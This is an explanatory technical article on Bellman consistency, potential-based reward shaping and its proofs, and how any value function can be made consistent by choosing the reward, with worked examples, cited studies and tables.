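# Potential-based reward shaping, and why Bellman consistency says nothing until the reward is fixed

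## What does it mean for a value function to be Bellman-consistent?

Potential-based reward shaping is a technique from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards. It changes the rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The algebra behind it is also relevant to a common test of whether an agent's evaluations are consistent with one another. The test applies to value functions, which score each situation by how much reward an agent can expect from then on. A value function passes, and is called Bellman-consistent, if its scores exactly satisfy an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman published in the 1950s. Whether they do depends on how the world moves from one situation to the next, how heavily later rewards count, and what the rewards are.

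### Markov decision processes and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a probability P(s′|s,a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s,a,s′) for each such step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities, or dynamics, depend only on the current state and action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat this as a requirement that each state include everything about the past that affects the future.

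An example MDP has two states, A and B, and a terminal state T, where the process stops. At A the agent can "stay", which leaves it at A, or "go", which moves it to B. At B it can go "back" to A or "finish", which moves it to T. Finishing gives a reward of 10, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward one step away is worth 0.9 times as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away is worth 0.81 times as much.

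A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Once a policy π is in place, every state has a value, the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts there and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start at s, follow π]

The Q-function, Q^π(s,a), is the same expectation for an agent that first takes action a and then follows π. Terminal states have value zero, since no reward comes after them.

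Discounted sums have a convenient property. The total from now on equals the first reward plus γ times the total from the next step on. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation for a policy:

V^π(s) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV^π(s′)], with a drawn from π and s′ from the dynamics

Suppose the agent in the example tosses a fair coin at every step. Its two values must then satisfy

V(A) = ½ · 0.9V(A) + ½ · 0.9V(B)

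V(B) = ½ · 0.9V(A) + ½ · 10

and solving the pair gives about 6.47 for A and 7.91 for B.

Tossing a coin is a poor way to collect the 10. Write V*(s) for the highest value that any policy achieves from s, and Q*(s,a) for the corresponding Q-function. These satisfy a second Bellman equation, the optimality equation, in which a maximum over actions takes the place of the average over the policy's choices:

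V*(s) = maxₐ E[R(s,a,s′) + γV*(s′)]

Q*(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′)]

The right-hand side of either Bellman equation is known as the backup, because it carries value back from later states to earlier ones. In the example the optimality equation for V* comes to

V*(A) = max{0.9V*(A), 0.9V*(B)}

V*(B) = max{0.9V*(A), 10}

V*(B) is at least 10, so V*(A) is at least 9. If staying were optimal in A, V*(A) would equal 0.9V*(A), which is impossible for a positive number. Moving to B must therefore be optimal, so V*(A) = 0.9V*(B). Going back from B would yield only 0.81V*(B), so finishing must be optimal there. Hence V*(B) = 10 and V*(A) = 9, and the four Q-values follow.

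| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| A | go | B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| B | back | A | 0 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| B | finish | T | 10 | 10 |

An agent that picks the action with the highest Q* in each state goes from A to B and finishes, which is the best it can do.

Calling a value function consistent is ambiguous unless we specify which Bellman equation it satisfies. The policy equation describes how well a given way of acting does, and the optimality equation describes how well one could do. The coin-tosser's values satisfy the policy equation for coin-tossing but not the optimality equation, because the best action at B yields 10 and the coin-tosser's value there is only 7.91.

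### Why each equation has exactly one solution

With the reward, the dynamics and a discount factor below 1 all fixed, only one value function passes each test. For the policy equation this is a matter of linear algebra. An MDP with n states gives n linear equations in n unknowns. Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues (2019), in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, write them compactly as

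V^π = r_π + γP^πV^π, and so V^π = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ r_π

where r_π lists the expected reward in each state under the policy, P^π is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities and I is the identity matrix. The step to the second formula needs the inverse to exist. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it does, in a version for Q-functions that carries over directly. Take any list of numbers x that are not all zero. Each entry of P^πx is an average of entries of x, so none is larger in size than the largest entry of x, and multiplying by γ shrinks them all. Subtracting γP^πx from x therefore cannot cancel x completely: at least a fraction 1 − γ of its largest entry survives. A square matrix that sends no non-zero list to zero is invertible.

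The maximum in the optimality equation makes it non-linear, and the proof takes another route. Imagine two different tables of Q-values and back up both under the same reward. The rewards cancel when one subtracts one result from the other, which leaves γ times an average difference between the best next-step scores in the two tables. The best scores at a state can differ by no more than the largest difference between matching entries, and averaging over next states cannot widen that. So the backup is a contraction:

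largest gap after the backup ≤ γ × largest gap before it

A solution is a table that the backup leaves unchanged. If there were two, the gap D between them would satisfy D ≤ γD, which forces D = 0 when γ is below 1. The same inequality implies that a solution exists, because repeated backups from any starting table converge to it. Agarwal and colleagues state that a table of Q-values satisfies the optimality equation if and only if it is Q*. Jamieson remarks in slides for a University of Washington course that this is almost an algorithm, since it is enough to find any table that solves the equation, and repeated backups are the standard way to find one.

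Sutton and Barto give the example of a can-collecting robot that has two battery levels and can search, wait or recharge. If γ is below 1, exactly one pair of values, one for each battery level, satisfies the two Bellman optimality equations, however many cans the robot finds and however fast its battery drains.

Without discounting, the Bellman equations can have more than one solution. If γ is 1 in the A-B-T example, they become V(A) = max{V(A), V(B)} and V(B) = max{V(A), 10}. Any equal pair of values from 10 upwards solves them. For example, both states could have a value of 50, A because the agent can move to B, and B because the agent can move back to A, although no agent can ever collect more than 10. Discounting rules out these circular solutions because it shrinks the value at each step around the loop.

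### An evaluator that fails the test

An evaluator is any system that assigns values to states or actions, rightly or wrongly, such as a neural network, a hand-written scoring rule or a person filling in a form. Suppose an evaluator gives V̂(A) = 5, V̂(B) = 2 and V̂(T) = 0. To test these values against the optimality equation, we compute the backup at each state from the evaluator's own values, then subtract the value it gave that state. The difference is the Bellman error. *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (2026) uses the same sign for the policy version, which is expected reward plus discounted next value, minus current value.

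At A, staying yields 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and going yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the backup is 4.5 and the Bellman error is 4.5 − 5 = −0.5. At B, going back yields 4.5 and finishing yields 10, so the backup is 10 and the Bellman error is 10 − 2 = 8. Both errors are nonzero, so the evaluator is not Bellman-consistent at either state.

Because of this failure, an agent at A that looks one step ahead with these scores prefers staying (4.5) to going (1.8), so it stays at A forever and collects no reward.

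The evaluator's scores are not the values of a suboptimal policy either. Dadashi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed reward, the value functions that policies can attain form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. Much of the space of possible scores lies outside it. In the example, the agent can earn reward from A only by going through B, so under any policy A is worth at most nine tenths as much as B. The evaluator scores A above B, so its scores can't be the values of any policy in this MDP while only finishing is rewarded.

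A Bellman error is different from an error in the value. The evaluator's score of 5 for A is 4 below the correct value, but the Bellman error there is small and has the opposite sign, as if 5 were slightly too high, because the backup at A uses the evaluator's score for B, which is far too low. The Bellman error at any single state can therefore be misleading, although a bound relates the largest Bellman error to the largest value error. Repeating the backup corrects the scores. The first round changes (5, 2) to (4.5, 10), and the second produces the correct values, (9, 10). The largest distance from V* falls from 8 to 4.5 and then to 0, faster than the contraction guarantees.

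### The appeal of a local check

Measuring how far an evaluator is from V* requires V*, which nobody has for most problems of interest. Sutton and Barto give the example of backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states. They estimate that solving its optimality equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. But checking the equation at one position requires only the evaluator's score for that position, its scores for the positions that can follow, and the rules of the game. The check does not require knowing the best policy, because the maximum is taken over the evaluator's own scores.

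In one of the textbook's exercises, an agent moves at random on a grid of 25 cells, with γ = 0.9. Checking that the centre cell's value of 0.7 is Bellman-consistent requires only the values of its four neighbours, which are 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, and the rewards for moving to them, which are all zero. The neighbours' values average 0.75, and multiplying by γ gives 0.675, which rounds to 0.7.

This locality makes the equation attractive to people who want to measure coherence, which is roughly whether a system's evaluations fit together as those of a single goal-directed agent would. In the 2024 essay *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, compares a value function to a cache of stored results, in which a few neighbouring entries can be enough to reveal a corrupted one. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General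 Intelligence* (2026) goes further and includes a Bellman-type condition in its definition of reinforcement learning, on the grounds that it enforces "temporal coherence of evaluative knowledge". Under that definition, the condition separates a reinforcement learner from a system that only predicts or describes.

*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relaxes the state-by-state test for estimates of a fixed policy's values made from logged data. It groups states with the same predicted value and requires only that, within each group, the predictions agree on average with reward plus discounted next value. Exact consistency implies this weaker property, but the reverse does not hold. The paper describes the property as "a minimal reliability requirement, not a guarantee of value accuracy". A group can pass on average while the predictions for individual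 states are wrong in opposite directions.

All these calculations require a reward as input. In logged data it is a recorded column of numbers, and in backgammon it comes from the rules. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it happens inside the agent's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The uniqueness proofs also assume a fixed reward. They compare two value functions under one reward, and the reward terms cancel only because they are the same.

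The evaluator's error of 8 at B likewise depends on the reward for finishing being 10. If the reward for finishing were 5, the same score of 2 would leave an error of 3. For a trained network or a person, we may have the scores but no agreed statement of the objective behind them, and then it is unclear what the check shows.

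## Why does adding a potential difference to the reward leave the best policy unchanged?

A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives a learner little guidance at the start, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed teaching animals complex behaviour by guiding them through simple acts.

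Added rewards can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it earned rewards while heading towards the goal and received no penalty for the rest of the circle. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar fault in a robot footballer that is rewarded for getting the ball. It learns to "vibrate" against the ball and never tries to score.

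The same thing can happen in the A-B-T example, where finishing from B earns 10 and γ is 0.9. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each arrival at B, because B is on the way to the 10. Going to B and finishing is then worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 from A. Moving back and forth between A and B forever earns 3 at once, 3 again two steps later, and so on, which comes to

3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + … = 3/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8

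Under the new reward the best policy never finishes.

The bonus pays for reaching B but charges nothing for leaving it. To correct this, the designer can give each state a number, its potential Φ, and add to the reward of every step

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(A) = Φ(T) = 0, moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the reward, and leaving B subtracts 3. Over a round trip from A to B and back, the discounted changes sum to 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0. Going from A to B and then finishing is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9, the same as under the original reward.

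### The theorem and two proofs

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that two MDPs have the same optimal policies if they differ only in their rewards, R in one and R + F in the other, where F has the form above. This holds for any potential function, subject to conditions given below. The designer does not need to know the dynamics, and the potential does not need to be a good guide to the task. According to *Reward Shaping*, Evan Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.

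The shortest proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Step t contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) for the state it reaches and −γᵗΦ(sₜ) for the state it leaves. The next step leaves the state that this one reached, so it contributes −γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁), and the two terms cancel. Such a sum telescopes, and only its two ends remain:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), summing from t = 0 to T − 1

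As the path gets longer, the factor γᵀ shrinks the first term to nothing, which leaves −Φ(s₀). That amount depends only on where the agent already is, and nothing it does from then on can alter it. Hence, for every policy π, good or bad,

V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

Q′^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − Φ(s)

where the primes mark values under the shaped reward. Subtracting the same number from every policy's value at a state cannot change which policy has the highest. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), does not change at all, because Φ(s) appears in both terms. A policy that falls short of the optimum by some amount also falls short by exactly that amount after shaping, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

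| State | Action | R | F | R + F | Q* | Shaped Q* | Advantage, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| A | go | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | back | 0 | −3 | −3 | 8.1 | 5.1 | −1.9 |
| B | finish | 10 | −3 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 0 |

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the analogy with potentials in physics, where the energy needed to climb from one point to another is the same by every route. Discounting complicates this slightly, because a loop can then earn shaping reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that it is too strong to say a loop never can, as people sometimes do when explaining the theorem. If Φ(B) were −3, leaving B would earn 3 and returning would lose 2.7, so a round trip from B would net 3 − 0.9 × 2.7 = 0.57. But an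 agent at B would gain nothing by looping, because finishing at once earns 3 in shaping reward and looping first earns 0.57 + 0.81 × 3, which is also 3.

A second proof goes through the Bellman equation. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, starts from the optimality equation for Q* and subtracts Φ(s) from both sides. Adding γΦ(s′) outside the maximum and subtracting Φ(s′) inside it changes nothing, so the result can be written

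Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the optimality equation for the reward R + F, with Q* − Φ as the Q-function. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ must be the optimal Q-function of the shaped MDP. Because the reward and the values can change together and still satisfy the equation, one can also choose values in advance and find a reward that fits them. The same freedom limits what an observer can infer about an agent's reward from its behaviour.

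Setting Φ = V* makes the optimal value of every state zero. In the example, Φ(A) = 9 and Φ(B) = 10, so going and finishing each earn a shaped reward of 0, staying earns −0.9 and going back earns −1.9. These are the advantages in the table. An agent with this reward doesn't need to plan, because the best action at each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. But a designer who knew V* would already have solved the task. Klassen concludes that, in practice, a good potential approximates V*. For a grid where each step costs 1 and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues used minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential.

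### Whether other bonuses can be safe

The theorem also has a converse. Ng and colleagues showed that any other kind of added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". This result assumes that the designer does not know the dynamics or the task reward. Every bonus that is not a potential difference does harm in some MDP, but it may do none in a particular MDP.

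The flat bonus for reaching B is not a potential difference, and whether it changes the best policy depends on the reward for finishing. Looping from B is worth about 4.74 times the bonus, because the first bonus arrives after two steps. If finishing is worth 10, a bonus below about 2.11 leaves the best policy unchanged. But if the designer chooses a bonus of 1 and finishing turns out to be worth only 4, the bonus makes looping worth more than finishing, about 4.74, even though finishing is still best under the original reward.

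A general argument for the converse compares two routes to the end. Suppose that the added reward F depends only on the current and next states, and that the dynamics may allow a step from any state straight to the terminal state T. Define Φ(s) as −F(s,T), with Φ(T) = 0. If F is not the potential difference for this Φ, there must be two states s and s′ for which

F(s,s′) + γF(s′,T) ≠ F(s,T)

So the route through s′ and the direct route earn different total bonuses. In an MDP where the agent at s can choose only between these routes, the task reward can favour the route with the smaller bonus by half the difference. Adding the bonus then makes the other route better. If F also depends on the action, the same argument works with two actions that lead to the same state in place of the two routes.

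The argument works only if we are free to choose the dynamics. Ng and colleagues' converse likewise assumes what *Reward Shaping* describes as complete transition dynamics, and the notes credit Jenner and colleagues with a similar converse under weaker assumptions. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant also preserves the best policy, as in ordinary utility theory, so potential differences are not the only safe change to a reward.

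### Conditions on the potential

The telescoping sum leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T) at the end of the path, and the theorem depends on that term being the same for every policy. When the process never ends, a bounded Φ is enough, but Φ may be unbounded if there are infinitely many states. Suppose an agent can walk along states numbered 0, 1, 2, …, and Φ(n) = 1/γⁿ. Each step forward earns a shaping reward of zero because the rise in potential cancels the discount, while waiting at state 0 forever earns a total of −1. Shaping therefore favours walking over waiting by 1, which could change the best policy.

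When the process does end, the potential of the final state can change which policy is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states that an agent can enter from the same place. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of zero, so the agent compares 1000γ with 100 + 10γ and prefers the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward to zero on the final step, but the same problem then arises in the states just before the end. Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero fixes it. The same applies to a state where a training run stops because time is up, even if that state is an ordinary one in other runs.

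The condition also explains why a constant bonus can change the best policy in some tasks but not in others. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 3 on every step is a potential difference, with Φ = −30 everywhere, because 0.9 × (−30) + 30 = 3. In an MDP without terminal states, this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. In the A-B-T example, Φ(T) must be 0, so the bonus for finishing would have to be 30, the discounted value of receiving 3 on every step forever. If the bonus for finishing is only 3, staying at A forever is worth 30, while going to B and then finishing is worth 3 + 0.9 × 13 = 14.7.

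The conditions are stricter without discounting, as expected, because the Bellman equation then admits circular solutions. The version Klassen gives for γ = 1 requires every policy to reach, with probability 1, an absorbing state where no more reward is available.

The potential does not need to stay fixed while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, let it depend on time and use

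F = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived at s and t′ the time at which it arrived at s′. The sum still telescopes, because the potential with which the agent enters a state is the one with which it leaves. They had agents learn with random potentials that never settled down, to demonstrate that the optimal policy survives even then. Before this, some researchers had supposed that an agent could not converge until its potential did.

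Many current algorithms store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, which can break the pairing. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two cases. If a program keeps the old potential for the state that a stored step left but uses a newer one for the state it reached, the terms no longer cancel and the proof fails. If it recalculates both terms with the current potential, each recalculation is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, but the reward changes as the potential does. These rewards all share an optimal policy, though a neural network trained on them may not find it.

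### Shaping as a choice of starting values

For one family of algorithms, we can say exactly what shaping does to the course of learning. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step it moves one entry some fraction α of the way towards a target, which is the reward received plus γ times the best entry for the next state:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) compares two learners that each keep a table of Q-values. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives only the task reward but starts with each entry higher by Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences, they make identical updates. Each update depends on the target minus the old entry. The higher starting values add γΦ(s′) to the target and Φ(s) to the old entry, so the difference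 grows by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which equals the shaping reward the other learner receives.

In the A-B-T example, suppose α = 1 and the shaped learner's table starts at zero, while the unshaped learner's table starts at 3 for both actions at B and zero elsewhere. When the agent first goes from A to B, the shaped learner's entry rises by its reward of 2.7. The unshaped learner receives no reward, but its entry also rises by 2.7 because its target is 0.9 × 3. When the agent finishes from B, the shaped learner's entry for that action goes from 0 to 7, and the unshaped learner's goes from 3 to 10. The tables always differ by 3 at B and agree at A.

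Identical updates lead to identical behaviour if the learner chooses actions using only the differences between Q-values at a state. Wiewiora calls such policies advantage-based. They include always taking the action with the highest Q-value, doing so except for occasional random choices, and the Boltzmann rule, which makes an action exponentially more likely the higher its Q-value. For these learners, the designer can add the potential to the initial Q-values before training instead of changing the reward.

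The proof assumes that the learner stores its values in a table. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa, the algorithm that Randløv and Alstrøm used, and to related methods. With continuous states, however, a designer may have no convenient way to set the starting values, and a shaping reward can convey information that the learner's representation could not hold. Devlin and Kudenko prove that the equivalence also fails when the potential changes during training, because no set of starting values can account for the later changes.

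The equivalence also means that a poor potential can greatly slow learning, even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the starting values are too low, a learner may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem to first reach a goal. In deterministic environments, sufficiently optimistic starting values reduce this to a polynomial number.

### Learning with the same optimum

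Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured this drawback and some others in a navigation experiment. An agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid to a goal in the opposite corner, passing through a single gap in a wall in one task and in a strip of lava in the other. Touching the lava ended the episode with no reward. The agent could see only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 square of the grid and had no memory. It learned by PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy directly. The researchers ran each condition ten times, for a total of 160 runs of three million steps each, and changed only the added reward.

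They tested two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest open path. Both were −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. A third condition repeated the mistake of the bicycle experiment by rewarding each reduction in straight-line distance without penalizing increases. The table gives the average area under the success curve, which would be 1 for an agent that succeeded every time from the beginning.

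| Task and view | No added reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Progress-only bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not run |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not run |

None of the 20 agents trained with the progress-only bonus learned either task, and nearly all their episodes ended in loops. By the researchers' calculation, moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells could earn a discounted total of about 2.0, comparable to the reward for reaching the goal. The straight-line potential contained the same information about distance, and most agents trained with it did learn.

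The two proper potentials share an optimal policy, but agents did not learn it equally well with both. The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, where agents without it mostly failed because they never found the gap. The evidence that it helped is stronger with the small view (p = 0.007) than with the large one (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential gave no detectable help in the lava task, and in the wall task with the small view, agents learned more slowly with it than without shaping.

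With the large view, shaping also raised the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava from 22.5% to 53%. Lava is terminal, so its potential must be zero, while every nonterminal cell has a negative potential. Stepping into lava therefore raises the potential and earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, this reward is about +0.5, compared with about +0.12 for the best step forward. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards have the same discounted sum whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the better policy, but an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the immediate +0.5.

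In the wall task with the small view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned and went round in loops, and this failure is still unexplained. Because the potential is negative, an agent that stands still gets a small reward at every step, and the researchers suspected that this caused the failure. They raised the potential by 1 everywhere except at terminal states, which turned the small reward into a small penalty, but two of ten agents still failed. The study covers only two small tasks and one configuration of PPO, and the results on deaths and loops come from exploratory analyses.

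The theorem applies almost exactly to this experiment. It is usually stated for policies that observe the full state, and these agents observed only part of it, but the sum telescopes along every path regardless of what the agent observes. The only gap is that Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not set the potential to zero when an episode reached the 324-step limit. With γ = 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

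*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses potentials to train language models as agents in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. An agent there learns only at the end whether it has succeeded, so every action in a failed attempt tends to get the same blame, including the sensible ones. The method has the model attempt each task several times and groups the moments at which it saw the same observation. The potential of an observation is the average return that followed it across all the attempts. An action gets credit if it leads to an observation with a higher potential, even if the attempt fails. In the paper's tests, the method performed strongly against other recent methods that compare groups of attempts.

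Zheng and colleagues say that the invariance theorem does not cover their credit, although it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). They rescale this difference within each group of matching observations, weight it more heavily on tasks where the model usually fails, and add it to the action's estimated advantage rather than to the reward. True shaping leaves advantages unchanged, but this method is meant to change the estimates of them. Its potential is an estimate of the current policy's value. Since the intermediate rewards are zero, the difference between successive potentials is a one-step estimate of how much better or worse the action was than expected. Its usefulness depends on how good those estimates are, and the paper's evidence for that is experimental.

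## Can any value function be made consistent by choosing the reward?

Any value function can be made consistent by choosing the reward, as long as its scores at terminal states are zero. In the A-B-T example, where finishing earns 10 and every other step earns 0, the evaluator that scores A at 5 and B at 2 fails the Bellman test at both states. With the same dynamics and discount factor of 0.9, infinitely many other rewards make 5 and 2 the exact optimal values. The three recipes below each produce such a reward for any scores in any finite MDP. When γ is below 1, the optimality equation has only one solution, so the scores of an evaluator that passes the test are the highest values any policy can achieve under that reward.

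### Three rewards for the same scores

The simplest recipe starts from an MDP in which no step earns anything, so every policy is worth zero everywhere. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers every value at s by Φ(s). Choosing Φ = −V̂ therefore raises every value from zero to V̂(s), and the shaping reward is

R(s,s′) = V̂(s) − γV̂(s′)

In the example, staying earns 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, going earns 5 − 1.8 = 3.2, going back earns 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, and finishing earns 2. An agent that stays at A forever collects 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. One that goes to B and finishes collects 3.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 5, and one that wanders between A and B before finishing also collects 5. Every policy is optimal because the discounted rewards telescope along each path, so their total equals the evaluator's score for the starting state on every run. This holds even when the dynamics are random, and the recipe does not require knowing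 them.

A second recipe keeps the real task and shapes it with Φ = V* − V̂, which is 4 at A and 8 at B. The optimal values become V* − Φ = V̂. With the shaped reward, staying earns 3.6 − 4 = −0.4, going earns 7.2 − 4 = 3.2, going back earns 3.6 − 8 = −4.4, and finishing earns 10 − 8 = 2. Shaping doesn't change advantages, so the best policy is still to go to B and finish. This recipe can't be used to fix a bad evaluator because it requires V*, but it proves that some reward makes V̂ consistent and keeps the original task's best behaviour.

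The last recipe uses a reward that depends on the current state alone:

R(s) = V̂(s) − γ maxₐ E[V̂(s′)]

All actions at a state then earn the same reward, so the reward comes out of the maximum in the optimality equation, which reduces to V̂(s) = V̂(s). A is the highest-scored state reachable from both A and B, so the reward is 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5 at A and 2 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 at B. The best policy from A is to stay there forever, which is worth 5. From B, it is to go to A and stay there, which is worth −2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.

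| Reward | stay | go | back | finish | Optimal at A | Optimal at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped zero reward | 0.5 | 3.2 | −2.5 | 2 | either | either |
| Shaped real task | −0.4 | 3.2 | −4.4 | 2 | go | finish |
| State-only reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | stay | back |

The same two values are Bellman-consistent under all three rewards, but the three sets of optimal policies differ. The optimal actions under the state-only reward and the shaped real task are opposite in both states. Any values are Bellman-consistent for some reward, so this fact alone tells us nothing about V̂ or about what an agent with these values should do.

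### Any behaviour can go with the scores

The other two rewards come from subtracting penalties from some actions in the shaped zero reward, while leaving at least one action in each state unpenalized. Under any such penalties, the best total at each state is still V̂(s), so the scores remain right, and the unpenalized actions are the optimal ones. Penalties of 0.9 for staying and 1.9 for going back produce the shaped real task. Penalties of 2.7 for going and 4.5 for finishing produce the state-only reward. In each of the two states, either action or both can be optimal, which gives nine possible combinations, and the scores 5 and 2 are compatible with all nine.

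*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this form to describe every reward that makes an expert's observed policy optimal. Each such reward comes from choosing any value for each state and any penalty of zero or more for each action the expert never takes. The proof adapts earlier work by Metelli and colleagues.

One reward function in the family gives another way to read a Bellman error. Under the real task, the evaluator's errors are −0.5 at A and 8 at B. If we subtract each state's error from the reward of both actions there, the rewards become 0.5, 0.5, −8 and 2, and the evaluator is exactly right. The optimal actions are then to stay at A and finish at B, the same actions an agent would choose under the real reward if it looked one step ahead with these scores. The scores therefore fit two readings of the error at B equally well. The evaluator may undervalue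 B, or it may be accurate about a different task in which every action at B earns 8 less reward.

The shaped zero reward is plainly constructed to fit the evaluator, since it rewards the agent according to changes in the value the evaluator assigns. The state-only reward is harder to dismiss as contrived. It gives a small positive reward for time spent at A and a negative reward for time spent at B, and a designer might well have written it without seeing the evaluator. Excluding such rewards requires a rule, fixed in advance, about which rewards count.

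The same freedom exists for the policy equation. No policy has the values 5 and 2 under the real reward, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that for any fixed policy, any list of values has a matching state-only reward:

R = (I − γP^π)V̂

For the agent that tosses a fair coin at every step, this reward is 5 − 0.9 × 3.5 = 1.85 at A and 2 − 0.9 × 2.5 = −0.25 at B. With this reward, the evaluator's scores are exactly that agent's values.

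### Counting unknowns and equations

Many reward functions are consistent with V̂ because there are more unknown rewards than equations. If the agent has k actions in each of n states, and the reward may depend on both the state and the action, there are nk unknown rewards. The optimality equation for V gives only n equations, one per state, so n(k − 1) numbers remain free. The example has four rewards and two equations, which leaves two free numbers.

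Because the equation contains a maximum over actions, it caps the reward for each action at a state and requires at least one reward to equal its cap. At A, for instance, the reward can be at most 0.5 for staying and at most 3.2 for going, and at least one of the two must be at its cap.

The free numbers are just enough to specify a policy, since k probabilities that sum to 1 contain k − 1 free numbers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make this exact for an agent that receives a bonus for acting unpredictably, and so takes better actions more often without ever ruling one out. They prove that for any values v and any policy π that gives every action some probability, exactly one reward makes v the optimal values and π the optimal policy:

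R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here λ sets the size of the bonus. The last two terms are the expected value of the shaped zero reward, and the first term gives a higher reward to actions the agent takes more often. With λ = 1 and the coin-tossing policy, the first term is log ½, or about −0.69, so the rewards for the scores 5 and 2 are −0.19, 2.51, −3.19 and 1.31. The bonus for tossing the coin adds back the 0.69 on each step. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts from the same theorem and concludes that observing a single expert leaves one free number per state in the reward.

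| Given | Reward may depend on | Unknowns | Equations | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | state and action | nk | n | n(k − 1) |
| V | state only | n | n | 0 |
| Q | state and action | nk | nk | 0 |

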